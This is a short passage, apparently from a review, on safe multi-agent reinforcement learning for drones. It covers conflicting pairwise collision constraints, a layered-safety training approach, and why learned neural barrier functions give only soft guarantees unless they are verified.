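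Tests for separate pairs can also conflict. A drone between two others in a narrow corridor may have to move right to stay clear of one and left to stay clear of the other, so no action satisfies both tests. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) trains the agents to reduce such conflicts instead of penalising safety violations directly. According to the paper, this makes the agents less overcautious than direct penalties do. Its experiments use small real drones and simulations of dense air traffic.

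Deng, Li and colleagues argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* that constrained optimisation and existing filters give teams only soft guarantees. They propose barrier functions learned by neural networks instead. But a learned barrier function can be wrong in states that were rare in its training data, so its guarantee is also soft unless someone verifies the network over all the states in which the agents will operate.
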